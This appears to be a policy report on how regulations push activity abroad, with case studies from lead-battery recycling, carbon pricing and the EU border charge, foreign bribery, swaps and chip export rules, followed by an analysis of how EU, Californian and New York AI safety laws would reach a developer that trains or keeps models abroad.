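
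Many of the dirtiest plants are costly to move. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reports that American paper, steel and oil-refining plants spent about 1% of their turnover on complying with environmental rules in 2005, compared with an average of 0.4% for all manufacturing. Few companies would abandon a working steelworks to save 1% of turnover. If a study averages such plants with the few that can move easily, the effect of regulation on those few may not show up in the result.

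Later researchers followed the same industries over time or studied sudden changes in the rules. The US Clean Air Act, for example, puts counties with dirty air under tighter controls, and several studies found that it shifted polluting industry to other parts of the country. Moving abroad is harder, but one study found that the Act increased American companies' investment in other countries, though not disproportionately in developing ones.

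The newer evidence is still disputed. Karlsson (2025) notes that many recent studies support the pollution haven hypothesis, but objects that none uses a gravity model consistent with trade theory. Gravity models predict trade from the size of two economies and the barriers between them, so researchers using a badly specified one could mistake ordinary trade for the effect of a rule.

### Old batteries and Mexican births

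The clearest case of displacement to a poorer country is the recycling of car batteries. Melting down used lead-acid batteries to recover the lead can release lead dust, which can damage children's brains and slow fetal growth. In January 2009 the United States cut its limit for lead in outdoor air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5.

Tanaka and colleagues followed the effects on both sides of the border, using a different comparison at each step.

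| What they measured | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in American air | Monitors near plants above the new limit, against monitors near plants already below it | Fell by an extra 0.242 micrograms, from an average of 0.549 |
| Used-battery exports to Mexico | Earlier years, and exports of other metal products | Roughly flat from 2005 to 2008, then up fourfold by the end of 2014 |
| Value added at Mexican recyclers | Similar Mexican metal industries | Up 243% in 2008–2013, against a 2% fall |
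| Low-weight births in Mexico | Mothers within two miles of a recycling plant, against mothers two to four miles away | Up 2 percentage points, from 9.5% |

Value added is the value of a plant's output minus the cost of the materials and services it buys. In the five years before the rule, value added grew by 62% at the Mexican recyclers and 78% in the similar industries, so the recyclers were not already growing faster.

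The figure for births is the change near the plants minus the change slightly farther away. In hospitals run by the health ministry, which mainly serve poorer families, the share of low-weight babies (under 2.5 kilograms) rose by 4.8 percentage points from 12.8%, and average birth weight fell by 38.5 grams. These figures compare mothers who gave birth in the same hospital in the same year. The researchers found no significant effect in private or other public hospitals.

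The effect on births is large compared with most research on pollution and infant health. An American study of new industrial plants found a rise of only 0.2 percentage points in the share of low-weight births within a mile. Tanaka and colleagues think that lead's toxicity and the mothers' poverty could explain the difference. They could not check how much lead reached the mothers, because Mexico did not systematically measure airborne lead outside its capital. They also found no robust effect on premature births. But exports, production and birth weights all changed after the American rule changed, which makes a coincidence unlikely.

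Most of the American industry stayed. Lead output from battery recycling fell by 13% between 2007 and 2014, and ten of the 15 plants open in 2007 were still running in 2014. One company announced a new plant in South Carolina. By one estimate, meeting the new limit would cost 14 plants a total of $9.6 million a year, or about $700,000 each. A modest cost was therefore enough to move part of the industry to a neighboring country whose limit was ten times as high.

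The United States did not weaken its rule in response, and in 2012 it tightened a separate standard for lead smelters, which may have added to the later displacement. Mexico introduced new controls on recycling plants in 2015, after press reports and investigations drew attention to the pollution. Because much of the Mexican industry's raw material came from the United States, American officials could also have blocked battery exports to plants without adequate filters, which would have worked like a supplier hook.

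### How large is the effect on average?

Battery recycling shows that a rule can move polluting work to a poorer country, but the researchers chose it partly because it was easy to study. Reviews of the wider evidence find smaller effects. Dechezleprêtre and Sato concluded that strict rules can reduce trade, jobs and new plants in the short run, especially in a small group of polluting and energy-intensive industries, but that these effects are small relative to general trends in production. They also considered the economist Michael Porter's theory that strict rules can pay for themselves by pushing companies to innovate. Companies developed cleaner technology, but the benefits did not seem large enough to cover the companies' costs.

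Research on carbon prices is especially useful because it covers many industries under one rule. Since 2005, the EU's emissions trading system has required power stations and large factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. "Carbon leakage" means that emissions rise elsewhere because of such a rule. Economists usually express it as a rate:

leakage rate = rise in emissions elsewhere ÷ fall in emissions under the rule

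At a rate of 25%, a cut of 100 tonnes in Europe lowers world emissions by only 75.

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 64 studies of trading systems around the world. Economic models predicted an average leakage rate of 27%, with estimates ranging from −8% to 90%. Studies of actual outcomes were less alarming, with one exception.

| Possible route for leakage | Studies pooled | Average effect (95% confidence interval) |
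|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 3 | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) |
| Shifting emissions within a company | 4 | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |
| Investment elsewhere | 4 | 1.07 (0.54 to 1.59) |

The rows use different measures, so the sizes of their results can't be compared. Only the investment result is clearly above zero. Companies seem to keep their existing plants running and build some new ones elsewhere, so displacement may take decades to show up in trade figures. But the evidence is thin, and the investment studies cover Chinese trial schemes as well as the European system. One European study found real but small investment leakage overall.

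The EU has also been lenient with companies so far. It gave vulnerable industries many of their emissions permits free, and most studies cover years when it was especially generous. The OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* reports that the system cut emissions by 10% between 2005 and 2012 without significant economic harm. Verde's *The Impact of the EU Emissions Trading System on Competitiveness* (2020) likewise found no evidence of widespread effects on competitiveness. Neither result can show what companies would do if they had to buy every permit at a high price.

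The free permits were a concession to the threat of relocation, granted before much production had moved. They kept the limit on total emissions but spared companies much of the cost. Bruegel's *Europe’s emissions trading system is an ally, not an enemy* (2026) described lobbying by heavy industry and some governments to weaken the system further in its 2026 review. According to Frontier Economics' *A turning point* (2026), their proposals included a gentler path for the carbon price, more years of free permits and, at the extreme, abolition. The threat of relocation has therefore influenced European policy more than the measured displacement would justify.

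### Which industries move?

Cleaning up battery recycling was expensive, especially for older plants, and both the used batteries and the recovered lead were easy to transport. Other industries with high clean-up costs are usually harder to move. Cement is heavy and cheap, so makers stay near their customers, and steelworks depend on ports, railways and equipment that lasts for decades.

Irfan Saleem and Giray Gozgor argue in ProMarket's *Concerns About Green Regulation Pushing Industry to Pollution Havens May Be Overstated* (2026) that cement and steel companies are more likely to cut output or delay investment at home than to move abroad. Customers may then import more, which raises foreign emissions even if no company moves a factory. They think makers of some basic chemicals could shift production more easily. Their own research on South Asia found that exports from some polluting industries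 had grown, but closer industry-level tests found little evidence that companies had moved there to escape rules.

Distance and borders also affect whether companies move production. Chinese companies shifted investment and emissions away from cities and provinces with trial carbon markets, although the carbon price in those markets averaged only about $5 a tonne. A company can move to another province without leaving its country's legal system or finding new customers. This may be why a low carbon price in China had clearer effects than a higher one in Europe.

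### Germany's Genetic Engineering Act

Germany may have loosened its biotechnology rules because companies were placing work abroad. Its Genetic Engineering Act of 1990 required laboratories and factories to register or obtain a permit before working with genetically modified organisms. Parliament eased the law in 1993, after the country's large chemical companies had placed biotechnology work in the United States.

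Much of that investment came too early for the Act to have caused it. Hoechst agreed in 1981 to give Massachusetts General Hospital about $70 million for research in molecular biology. BASF chose Massachusetts for a biotechnology centre before the Act passed. The Act also removed a legal obstacle for the industry. In November 1989 a court in Hesse had blocked Hoechst's plant for genetically engineered insulin because no law expressly allowed such plants, and the Act allowed them.

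German companies would probably have invested heavily in America under any German law, because the United States had the leading university laboratories, the first biotechnology companies and the largest market for drugs. The Swiss company Roche, based outside the Act's reach, bought a majority of the Californian company Genentech in 1990. Public opposition and legal uncertainty in the 1980s may still have pushed companies abroad, as political uncertainty did with the stem cell scientist Roger Pedersen.

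The 1993 amendment shortened deadlines, let the lowest-risk plants register instead of seeking a permit, and dropped public hearings for them. Its supporters argued that Germany was becoming less competitive as a place to do biotechnology. Scientists separately complained that the Act required too much paperwork for harmless experiments. Concern about relocation was therefore one reason for the change, but the evidence that the Act had driven work abroad is weak. Riskier work still needed a permit, and EU directives from 1990 stopped Germany from going below a common minimum. German biotechnology grew quickly later in the decade, but it is hard to credit the looser rules because a federal funding contest began in 1995.

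### Charging for carbon at the border

The EU uses a charge on imports to try to stop producers from moving abroad to avoid its carbon price. Its carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions from making these goods, at a price linked to that of EU permits. Neder (2026), in *A guide to the EU CBAM*, explains that the charge is meant to replace free permits as protection against competitors with lower carbon costs. A steelmaker that moves abroad but still sells to the EU should then save nothing on carbon costs.

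The charge applies to goods imported since January 2026, but it starts small because European producers still receive most of their free permits. Where the exporter has paid no carbon price, it works roughly like this:

charge = (emissions − benchmark × share still free) × EU carbon price

The benchmark is the emissions for which an efficient European plant would originally have received free permits. Suppose a tonne of foreign steel causes 2 tonnes of emissions, the benchmark is 1.5 tonnes and the carbon price is €80. In 2026, when 97.5% of the free permits remain, the importer owes about €43. In 2034, when free permits for these goods end under the original schedule, the importer would owe €160.

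No importer has bought a certificate yet, because sales for 2026 imports begin on 1 February 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*), so it is too early to say whether the charge has kept any factory in Europe. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, border charges lower the leakage rate by about eight percentage points, which would leave most of the predicted leakage in place.

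An early effect may be on policy abroad. Haas (2026) reports in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* that the EU deducts carbon prices producers have already paid in other countries, and that its detailed rules recognise Turkey's new trading system. This gives governments a reason to tax their exporters' emissions, because they can keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. Saleem and Gozgor warn, however, that some countries might adopt a carbon price on paper and not enforce it.

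Customs officers can't tell from inspecting a steel beam how much carbon was emitted to make it, so the EU relies on accredited verifiers to check emissions reports from foreign plants. The Brussels Times' *EU prepares for stricter carbon checks on imports with new guidance* (2026) describes how the EU is preparing these verifiers. If importers use standard estimates instead of a plant's own figures, the carbon charge may be too high for clean producers or too low for dirty ones.

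Companies can reduce or avoid the EU's carbon border charge even when they report their emissions accurately. A foreign company with one clean steelworks and one dirty one can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without cutting its total emissions. A manufacturer can also move abroad, make machines from steel that isn't subject to a carbon price, and export them to Europe. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the charge to about 180 products that contain a lot of steel or aluminium. A year later the EU's governments and parliament reached a provisional deal on strengthening the system, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026).

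European exporters object instead that a charge on imports into Europe doesn't help them compete elsewhere. As free permits disappear, a German steelmaker selling to Brazil will have to pay for its emissions, while a rival outside the EU may pay nothing. The German company could therefore still gain by producing abroad for foreign customers. Some trading partners object to the charge itself. India says it puts an unfair burden on poorer countries, and Russia began a complaint at the World Trade Organization in 2025.

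## When can a government bind its own citizens, companies and grant-holders abroad?

A border charge affects only imports. If a government objects to what its citizens, companies or grant-holders do abroad, and none of what they make there is imported, it has to regulate them through their nationality or their funding.

International law lets a state regulate its nationals wherever they are. In the 1920s Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive, moved to France rather than testify about a bribery scandal in Washington. A court summoned him home and, when he refused, fined him $60,000, which it collected from property he had left in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld the fines in 1932 because Blackmer was still a citizen. The court did not need help from the French police, but collecting the money would have been harder if he had taken all his property with him.

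### The presumption against extraterritoriality

A state may have the power to regulate its nationals abroad, but a given law may not apply to them there. American courts presume that Congress legislates only for American territory unless it clearly indicates otherwise. In 1991, the Supreme Court held that the federal ban on job discrimination did not protect an American working for an American oil company in Saudi Arabia. Congress extended the law to such workers later that year. A legislature can overcome the presumption by adding a sentence to a law, but without one, regulators and prosecutors cannot easily apply an old law to new activity abroad.

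Courts apply the presumption against extraterritoriality in two steps. They first ask whether Congress clearly made a law's provision apply abroad. If it did not, they ask whether the conduct the provision targets took place in the United States. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* traces this test to the 2016 *RJR Nabisco* case.

An effect on the American economy may not be enough for American law to reach conduct abroad. In *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023), an American maker of industrial remote controls had sued foreign companies for copying its brand. According to the law firm White & Case, a lower court let it recover profits lost on foreign sales because the loss affected American commerce. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and limited such claims to infringing use inside the country. Transnational Litigation Blog's *The New (Old) Presumption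 Against Extraterritoriality* notes that the test for applying American law abroad has changed a lot recently, and that the law's reach changes with it.

Even a clearly worded law is hard to enforce in another country. Police cannot search an office or arrest a suspect there without the host government's permission, so they have to ask it for evidence or extradition. Extradition usually requires that the act be a crime in both countries, and many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens. Foreign victims can sometimes sue a company in its home country, as Nigerian families did in *Abdullahi v. Pfizer*, but the US Supreme Court has since limited these suits by applying the presumption that US law does not reach conduct abroad.

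### German scientists and foreign stem cells

Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 prohibits destroying embryos to make stem cells, but it did not cover importing cells that foreign laboratories had already made. The Bundestag therefore passed the *Stem Cell Act* (2002), partly to stop German demand from causing laboratories elsewhere to destroy embryos. The act limited German scientists to stem cell lines from before 2002. Anyone who imported or used embryonic stem cells without approval faced up to three years in prison or a fine, according to Taupitz's *The German Stem Cell Act*.

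Suppose a biologist in Bonn designed an experiment with a colleague in Stockholm, who carried it out there on a stem-cell line created in 2004. The work would have been legal in Sweden, and the cells would never have entered Germany. Lawyers disagreed about whether "use" in the German law meant only use in Germany. Taupitz thought so, but warned that close collaboration was still risky because German criminal law can hold someone in Germany responsible for a joint act that a partner carries out abroad.

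Helping to create new stem cell lines was more clearly illegal. Officials and lawyers told Stafford, in *Stem cell collaboration illegal*, that scientists in Germany could be prosecuted for collaborating with foreign colleagues on this work. Leaving the country was perhaps the only legal way to do it, but professors at German universities could still be at risk, because they are usually public officials and remain criminally liable for some of what they do abroad. A legal opinion for the German Research Foundation, the country's main research funder, advised them to take particular care, according to The Scientist's *DFG seeks to clarify stem cell rules*.

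Taupitz describes no prosecutions, but the threat alone isolated German scientists. They seldom managed to join international projects, and foreign scientists worried that they too might be liable. In 2006 the Research Foundation said it knew of scientists who had avoided or left the field, partly because they saw no prospects in it. Stafford's *Germany drafts stem cell plan* reports that the government was also preparing legal guidance for scientists who wanted foreign partners.

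In April 2008 parliament chose between five proposals, which ranged from abolishing the criminal penalty to banning all import and use of embryonic stem cells. By 346 votes to 228 it limited the Act to cells "in Germany", a change meant to remove the legal uncertainty about working with foreigners. The same vote allowed lines created before May 2007, which gave scientists access to better cells, some of them free of restrictive foreign licences.

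Taupitz, who had argued for reform, also doubts that the original law protected many embryos. Laboratories can copy a stem cell line almost indefinitely, and scientists worldwide wanted the lines, so an order from a German laboratory was unlikely to cause another embryo's destruction.

Parliament relaxed the rule because it cut scientists off from work abroad, rather than because they had left in large numbers. Little movement of research abroad has been measured. The amendment left the Embryo Protection Act unchanged, so a scientist in Germany who helps to create a stem cell line abroad still commits a crime.

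### Bribing foreign officials

In the mid-1970s more than 400 American companies admitted making questionable payments, many of them bribes to foreign officials. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 (FCPA), which makes it a crime to give a foreign official anything of value to win or keep business. It binds American citizens and companies, and foreign companies that list their shares in the United States. Listed companies must also keep accurate accounts, which makes bribes harder to hide.

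For two decades the United States was almost alone in enforcing such a law. German companies could even deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income. American companies complained that they were losing business, and in 1988 Congress loosened parts of the Act and asked the president to persuade other rich countries to adopt similar laws. In 1995 the economist James Hines found that American business activity in countries where bribery was common had fallen sharply after 1977, which suggests that the law had lost American companies business.

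The result was the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997. Each member must make foreign bribery a crime, help other members obtain evidence and treat the offence as grounds for extradition. Members also review one another's enforcement. The convention now has 46 members, including all the large Western exporters, but China and India have not joined.

American prosecutors brought only a few cases a year under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) until the mid-2000s, then many more. Most of the biggest FCPA settlements have involved foreign companies. In 2008 the German company Siemens paid about $1.6 billion, split roughly equally between American and German authorities. In 2020 Airbus agreed to pay about €3.6 billion to France, Britain and the United States, with France taking the largest share. Foreign companies could avoid part of the law by giving up their American investors, but few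 want to.

Companies have often tried to get round the law by paying a local agent and not asking what the agent does with the money. The FCPA covers payments through agents if the company knows about them, and deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge. Individuals can still fall outside the Act. Lawrence Hoskins, a British manager at the French engineering company Alstom, faced charges over bribes in Indonesia. In 2018 an appeals court, relying partly on the presumption against extraterritoriality, held that prosecutors could not charge him as an accomplice unless he belonged to one of the groups the Act covers. Prosecutors then tried to show that he was an agent of Alstom's American subsidiary, but ultimately failed.

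Companies that no member country regulates can also take the business. Research by Terrence Chapman, Nathan Jensen and colleagues on foreign companies in Vietnam suggests that companies from countries outside the convention bribed more as member countries tightened enforcement.

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to open almost no new cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) for 180 days, arguing that excessive enforcement made American companies less competitive. In June the department ended the pause and issued guidelines that concentrated enforcement on bribes that involved drug cartels, threatened national security or took business from identifiable American companies. According to press reports, the department dropped about half of its open FCPA investigations.

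Enforcement then resumed on a smaller scale. In October 2025 prosecutors charged the parent company of Smartmatic, which makes voting machines, over alleged bribes in the Philippines. The company denies wrongdoing. The next month a Guatemalan mobile phone company owned by Millicom agreed to pay about $118 million. Britain, France and Switzerland had meanwhile set up a joint anti-corruption taskforce.

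The pause weakened enforcement of the law without changing its text. Prosecutors generally have at least five years to bring charges, so a company that paid bribes in 2025 could still be prosecuted under a later administration. French or British prosecutors could also charge it, which would have been very unlikely before the convention.

### How banks deleted a guarantee

A swap is a contract to exchange payments, for example a variable interest rate for a fixed one. Swaps that the American insurer AIG had sold through its London office helped cause its collapse in 2008, which led to a $182 billion bailout. Congress then passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which requires banks to trade the most common swaps on open electronic platforms. The law covers swaps abroad if they have "a direct and significant connection" with American commerce.

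The regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), had to decide which foreign affiliates of American banks met that test. In 2013 it chose those whose American parent guaranteed their swaps. Nearly all such contracts had a guarantee at the time, so this seemed to cover almost everything. *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* (Levinson, 2015) describes how banks then asked their clients to accept contracts without one. One lawyer estimated that the five largest banks had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts by mid-2014.

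American banks were trading as much in euro interest rate swaps with other dealers in August 2014 as in January 2013. Their recorded monthly trading fell from over $1 trillion to $125 billion because the data now counted their London affiliates as European. *Centralized Trading, Transparency, and Interest Rate Swap Market Liquidity*, a 2018 study of swap transactions, also found that trading in euro swaps between dealers had moved from the United States to Europe, which is consistent with an attempt to avoid the platform rule.

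Bank executives gave Levinson another reason. They said that European exchanges were refusing to let American banks trade, to avoid coming under the CFTC's rules, and that clients were threatening to go to foreign banks. If so, this was still regulatory arbitrage, but the clients and exchanges started it.

It is also unclear how much risk left the United States. Without a guarantee, the parent bank has no legal duty to pay its affiliate's debts, so the industry's lobbying group argued that the change made Americans safer. Critics expected the parent to rescue the affiliate anyway, and taxpayers to rescue the parent. Most clients paid about the same for a swap without a guarantee as for one with it. They may have expected a rescue too, or had little choice. One hedge fund's lawyer said JP Morgan had told the fund to sign or find another bank.

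The CFTC's response went back and forth:

| Date | What the CFTC or its staff did |
|---|---|
| July 2013 | Applied its rules to affiliates with a parent's guarantee |
| 14 November 2013 | Said some rules also applied when staff in the United States arranged swaps between foreign parties |
| 26 November 2013 | Suspended that advice |
| July 2014 | Asked five banks why they were removing guarantees |
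| May 2016 | Finished cross-border rules on collateral |
| July 2020 | Narrowed the definition of a guarantee and dropped the 2013 advice on staff |

American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury* reported the 2014 letters, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC Cross-Border Swaps Rule* (2020) gives the dates of the suspension and the collateral rules. The collateral rules were originally meant to cover even affiliates without a guarantee, but *Double standards* pointed out that under the proposal such affiliates would still escape the CFTC's trading and reporting requirements.

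The suspension came in November 2013, twelve days after the advice. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on the Final Rule* (2020) reports that foreign dealers, including affiliates of American banks, had warned that they might move their swap business out of the country. This is good evidence that the threat to leave weakened regulation, although the dealers also argued that the risks fell mainly on other countries.

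Berkovitz, a CFTC commissioner, thought the 2020 rule encouraged banks to book swaps abroad while their American staff kept negotiating them. Some American banks were already booking nearly half of their swaps with other banks through foreign subsidiaries. The rule created a new category for large, risky foreign subsidiaries, but the CFTC expected "few, if any" subsidiaries to fall into it.

The CFTC's chairman replied in *Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert in Support of Final Cross-Border Swap* (Tarbert 2020) that nearly all G20 countries had by then adopted similar rules, so the United States no longer had to police the whole market. If he was right, a swap booked in London in 2020 escaped much less regulation than one booked there in 2013. Berkovitz's strongest objection was that the new test for judging foreign rules was too vague to ensure that they were similar.

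### Americans in Chinese chip companies

The United States has long restricted exports of American chipmaking equipment, and in October 2022 it also restricted the people who work with it. A "US person", which includes citizens, green card holders and American companies, now needs a licence for certain work that supports advanced chipmaking in China. Tom's Hardware's *Two execs of China-based chipmaking tools producer resign to meet U.S. requirements* lists the original thresholds, which covered advanced processors and denser memory chips.

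The current rule, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* in the eCFR, applies to equipment that other American export rules do not reach. People need a licence to approve or make deliveries of this equipment, or to service it, and officials will normally refuse one. The rule excludes clerical work. It also exempts Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in listed friendly countries, unless a Chinese company owns a majority of the employer. An American can therefore do work for a Japanese company that would be illegal to do for a Chinese one.

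The rule affected a fairly small group of people, and outsiders could easily find them. Jeong, in *What about US export controls... "At least 43 Americans hold executive positions"*, reported that the Wall Street Journal had counted 43 American executives at 16 Chinese chip companies, mostly from public filings. Gordon (2022), in *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms*, thought the rule could affect hundreds of executives.

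Companies reacted within weeks. Naura, a large maker of chipmaking tools, told its American engineers to stop research and development, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Top Chip Toolmaker Directs U.S. Engineers to Suspend Work*. Fudzilla's *Yangtze Memory Technologies forces US employees to leave* reported that the memory chipmaker was asking American staff to resign, and that another company was negotiating the departure of several Americans who would not give up their passports. The rule later seemed likely to affect fewer people than companies had feared, according to TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working*, so some employers may have done more than it required.

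Americans at Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), a toolmaker in Shanghai, responded in different ways. *Tech war* (Zhang) reports that two directors left the board within months. *China's top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside* (Shen) reports that two executives later gave up their core technical roles but stayed with the company. All four cited personal reasons.

AMEC's founder, Gerald Yin, gave up his American citizenship instead. He had spent years in Silicon Valley before starting the company in 2004. AMEC's annual reports listed him as American for 2022, omitted his nationality for 2023 and listed him as Chinese for 2024 (zhangxinyue, 2025, *China Semiconductor CEO Renounces U.S. Citizenship Amid Intensifying Tech Tensions with Washington*). The company gave no reason, but the chip rule is an obvious possibility. Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai*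 (2026) reports that Yin planned to sell about 7% of his stake in AMEC to pay taxes connected with the change of citizenship.

The rule clearly changed who did the work, but we don't know whether it slowed Chinese chipmaking. AMEC's revenue rose by 45% in 2024, though American limits on imported equipment gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy from it. The company also said that losing the two executives' technical leadership would do no significant harm, but it would probably have said that in any case.

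### European grants and "ethics dumping"

The EU uses its research budget to influence scientists outside its territory. Its main programme, Horizon Europe, is worth about €95 billion over seven years. It will not fund research that every member state prohibits, wherever the research takes place. Applicants who plan to work outside the EU must confirm that at least one member state would allow the same activity.

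This condition is looser than it may seem. The EU can fund stem cell research that is illegal in Germany but legal in Sweden, as long as the research does not take place in a country that forbids it. The EU also relies heavily on what applicants tell it, although ethics experts review the more sensitive projects.

The European Commission popularised the term "ethics dumping" for research that scientists take to a poorer country because it would be unacceptable at home. One disputed case is a trial of about 150,000 women in Mumbai that began in 1998 with American government money. Half the women were offered a cheap test for cervical cancer, and the other half received only health education. Critics said no ethics committee in the United States would have let researchers leave women unscreened, since doctors already knew that screening saves lives. The researchers replied that India had no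 national screening programme, so the women would not have been screened anyway. The test cut deaths from the disease by 31%, and the trial gave poor countries a screening method they could afford.

A simple rule of "do nothing abroad that you could not do at home" might have prevented that trial. A 2018 code for research in poor countries, from an EU-funded project, allows exceptions for specific local conditions, such as diseases that rich countries do not have. Under the code, researchers are also expected to involve local people in planning a study. That should help to separate research that meets a local need from research that merely takes advantage of weak rules, but the code leaves much to the judgement of ethics committees.

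Scientists can also escape a grant condition by finding another funder. Nikos Logothetis, a leading brain scientist in Germany, announced in 2020 that he was moving his research on monkeys to a new institute in Shanghai. Animal rights activists had campaigned against him for years, and he had faced a prosecution that ended without a conviction. His research was legal in Germany, so he was not escaping a ban. But even if he had been, European grant rules would not have applied to the new laboratory, because Chinese institutions were paying for it.

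### What made the hooks hold

Governments could more easily bind people who were few and easy to identify. Prosecutors could have found German stem cell scientists from their papers, and American chip executives from company filings. Bribes are much harder to see, which is one reason the FCPA also regulates accounts. But visibility was not enough for the CFTC, which was dealing with five well-known banks and could see their trades disappear from the American data.

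The banks escaped because the rule's reach depended on a clause that they could easily delete. Citizenship is much harder to give up, and so is a professorship or a listing on the New York Stock Exchange. The American research policy of July 2026 relies on a similar deterrent, the loss of federal grants. Citizenship is also easier for some people to give up than for others. Yin had a company in Shanghai and a Chinese nationality to return to, while an engineer with children at school in California would probably change jobs instead. Rules based on nationality are therefore weakest against people who have already built their careers abroad.

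A government's rules for its citizens and companies abroad work better when other countries have similar laws, because companies have fewer places to go and foreign police and courts are more willing to assist. Germany had neither advantage with stem cells, because Britain and Sweden welcomed the research it was trying to discourage. The United States gained both with bribery, but only after its companies had spent twenty years competing against rivals who could bribe legally.

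## What would still bind an AI developer that trained its models abroad?

An American AI company that wanted to escape a safety law could rent chips abroad for a training run while its engineers stayed in San Francisco. It could also send the engineers abroad, move the whole business, or change only the country where it is registered.

The training run is the easiest part to move. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, by passing huge amounts of data through thousands of chips for weeks or months. Engineers control the process over a network, so they don't need to be near the chips. If the run moves abroad, the home government can no longer inspect the data centre, but it can still regulate the company, its staff and its customers.

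Moving the researchers is harder, because many would rather change jobs than emigrate. If the entire company left, the home government would have to rely on its control over its own market, suppliers and citizens.

An AI developer would gain little from registering elsewhere, though shipowners gain a lot from it. The main AI laws depend on what a company trains, sells and earns, and hardly at all on where it is registered. OpenAI and Anthropic are already registered in Delaware and do much of their work in California.

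### A Californian model trained in the Gulf

Suppose a San Francisco company with $20 billion in annual revenue rents a data centre in Abu Dhabi and trains a model there using 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Lawmakers use the number of operations, known as training compute, as a rough measure of how powerful a model is. The company then sells access to the model in the United States and Europe.

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as the Amsterdam law scholar Quintais explains in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2025). Training the model in Abu Dhabi therefore doesn't exempt the company if it offers the model in the EU. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS, basic duties begin at 10²³ training operations and the heaviest ones at 10²⁵.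 The company's model is 30 times above the higher threshold, so the company must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $600 million in this example, and can order it to withdraw the model. The company could escape these duties only by giving up its European customers.

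The California Legislature's *SB 53* (29 September 2025) covers developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The definition applies wherever the model was trained. The company's managers and engineers are also in California, so the state has a strong claim to regulate them. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of this size.

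New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same thresholds but adds a geographical test. It covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Selling access to New Yorkers would meet that test. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports.

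MultiState notes that SB 53 has no such geographical clause, and that New York's clause could help that state's law survive a challenge under the "dormant Commerce Clause", a constitutional doctrine that stops American states from unduly burdening trade beyond their borders. SB 53 is probably safe when California applies it to a company in San Francisco. If the company moved to Texas, a court might have to decide whether selling to Californians was enough for California to apply the law to it.

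In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Training abroad would not release a company that signed from its promise, but the accord is voluntary, so breaking it carries no penalty of its own.

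| Rule | Trigger | Gulf-trained model sold in the US and EU | Same model, used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing the model on the EU market | Applies | Mostly does not apply |
| SB 53 | Training a frontier model; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Applies | Applies, with regular reports on internal use |
| RAISE Act | Same thresholds, plus a link to New York | Applies from January 2027 | Applies only if people develop or run the model partly in New York |
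| White House accord | The company's signature | Promise stands | Promise stands |

The American government also has leverage through suppliers, because the data centre in Abu Dhabi would probably need American chips and a licence to import them.

### A model that is never sold

The company might use its model only internally. Axios reported in November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Their concern was safety, but withholding a model from release would also take it outside most market-access rules.

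A company can profit from a model without selling it. It could use the model to write software, trade on financial markets or help design the next model. It could also train a smaller model to imitate the original (distillation) and sell that. New York's lawmakers removed distilled models from the final RAISE Act, though one that crossed the ordinary compute threshold would still be covered.

Quintais writes that models used solely for internal processes or research before release are "largely exempt" from the EU's rules. But under Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the AI Act, the exemption does not cover internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights. A model that answers customers' questions behind the scenes would probably not be exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover a model that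 only helps researchers design next year's product.

SB 53 also covers a developer's internal use of its models. A large developer's published framework must assess catastrophic risk from that use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The developer must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). These summaries are due every three months, or on another agreed schedule, according to a California Legislature analysis.

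California would learn from these reports that a powerful model exists, even if no customer ever sees it, but the reports would not give the state power to stop the company from using it. Officials receive a summary written by the company, and they would struggle to check it against computer records in Abu Dhabi. An employee in California who knew the summary was false could report it, since SB 53 protects whistleblowers. This safeguard would be weaker if the people running the model moved abroad as well.

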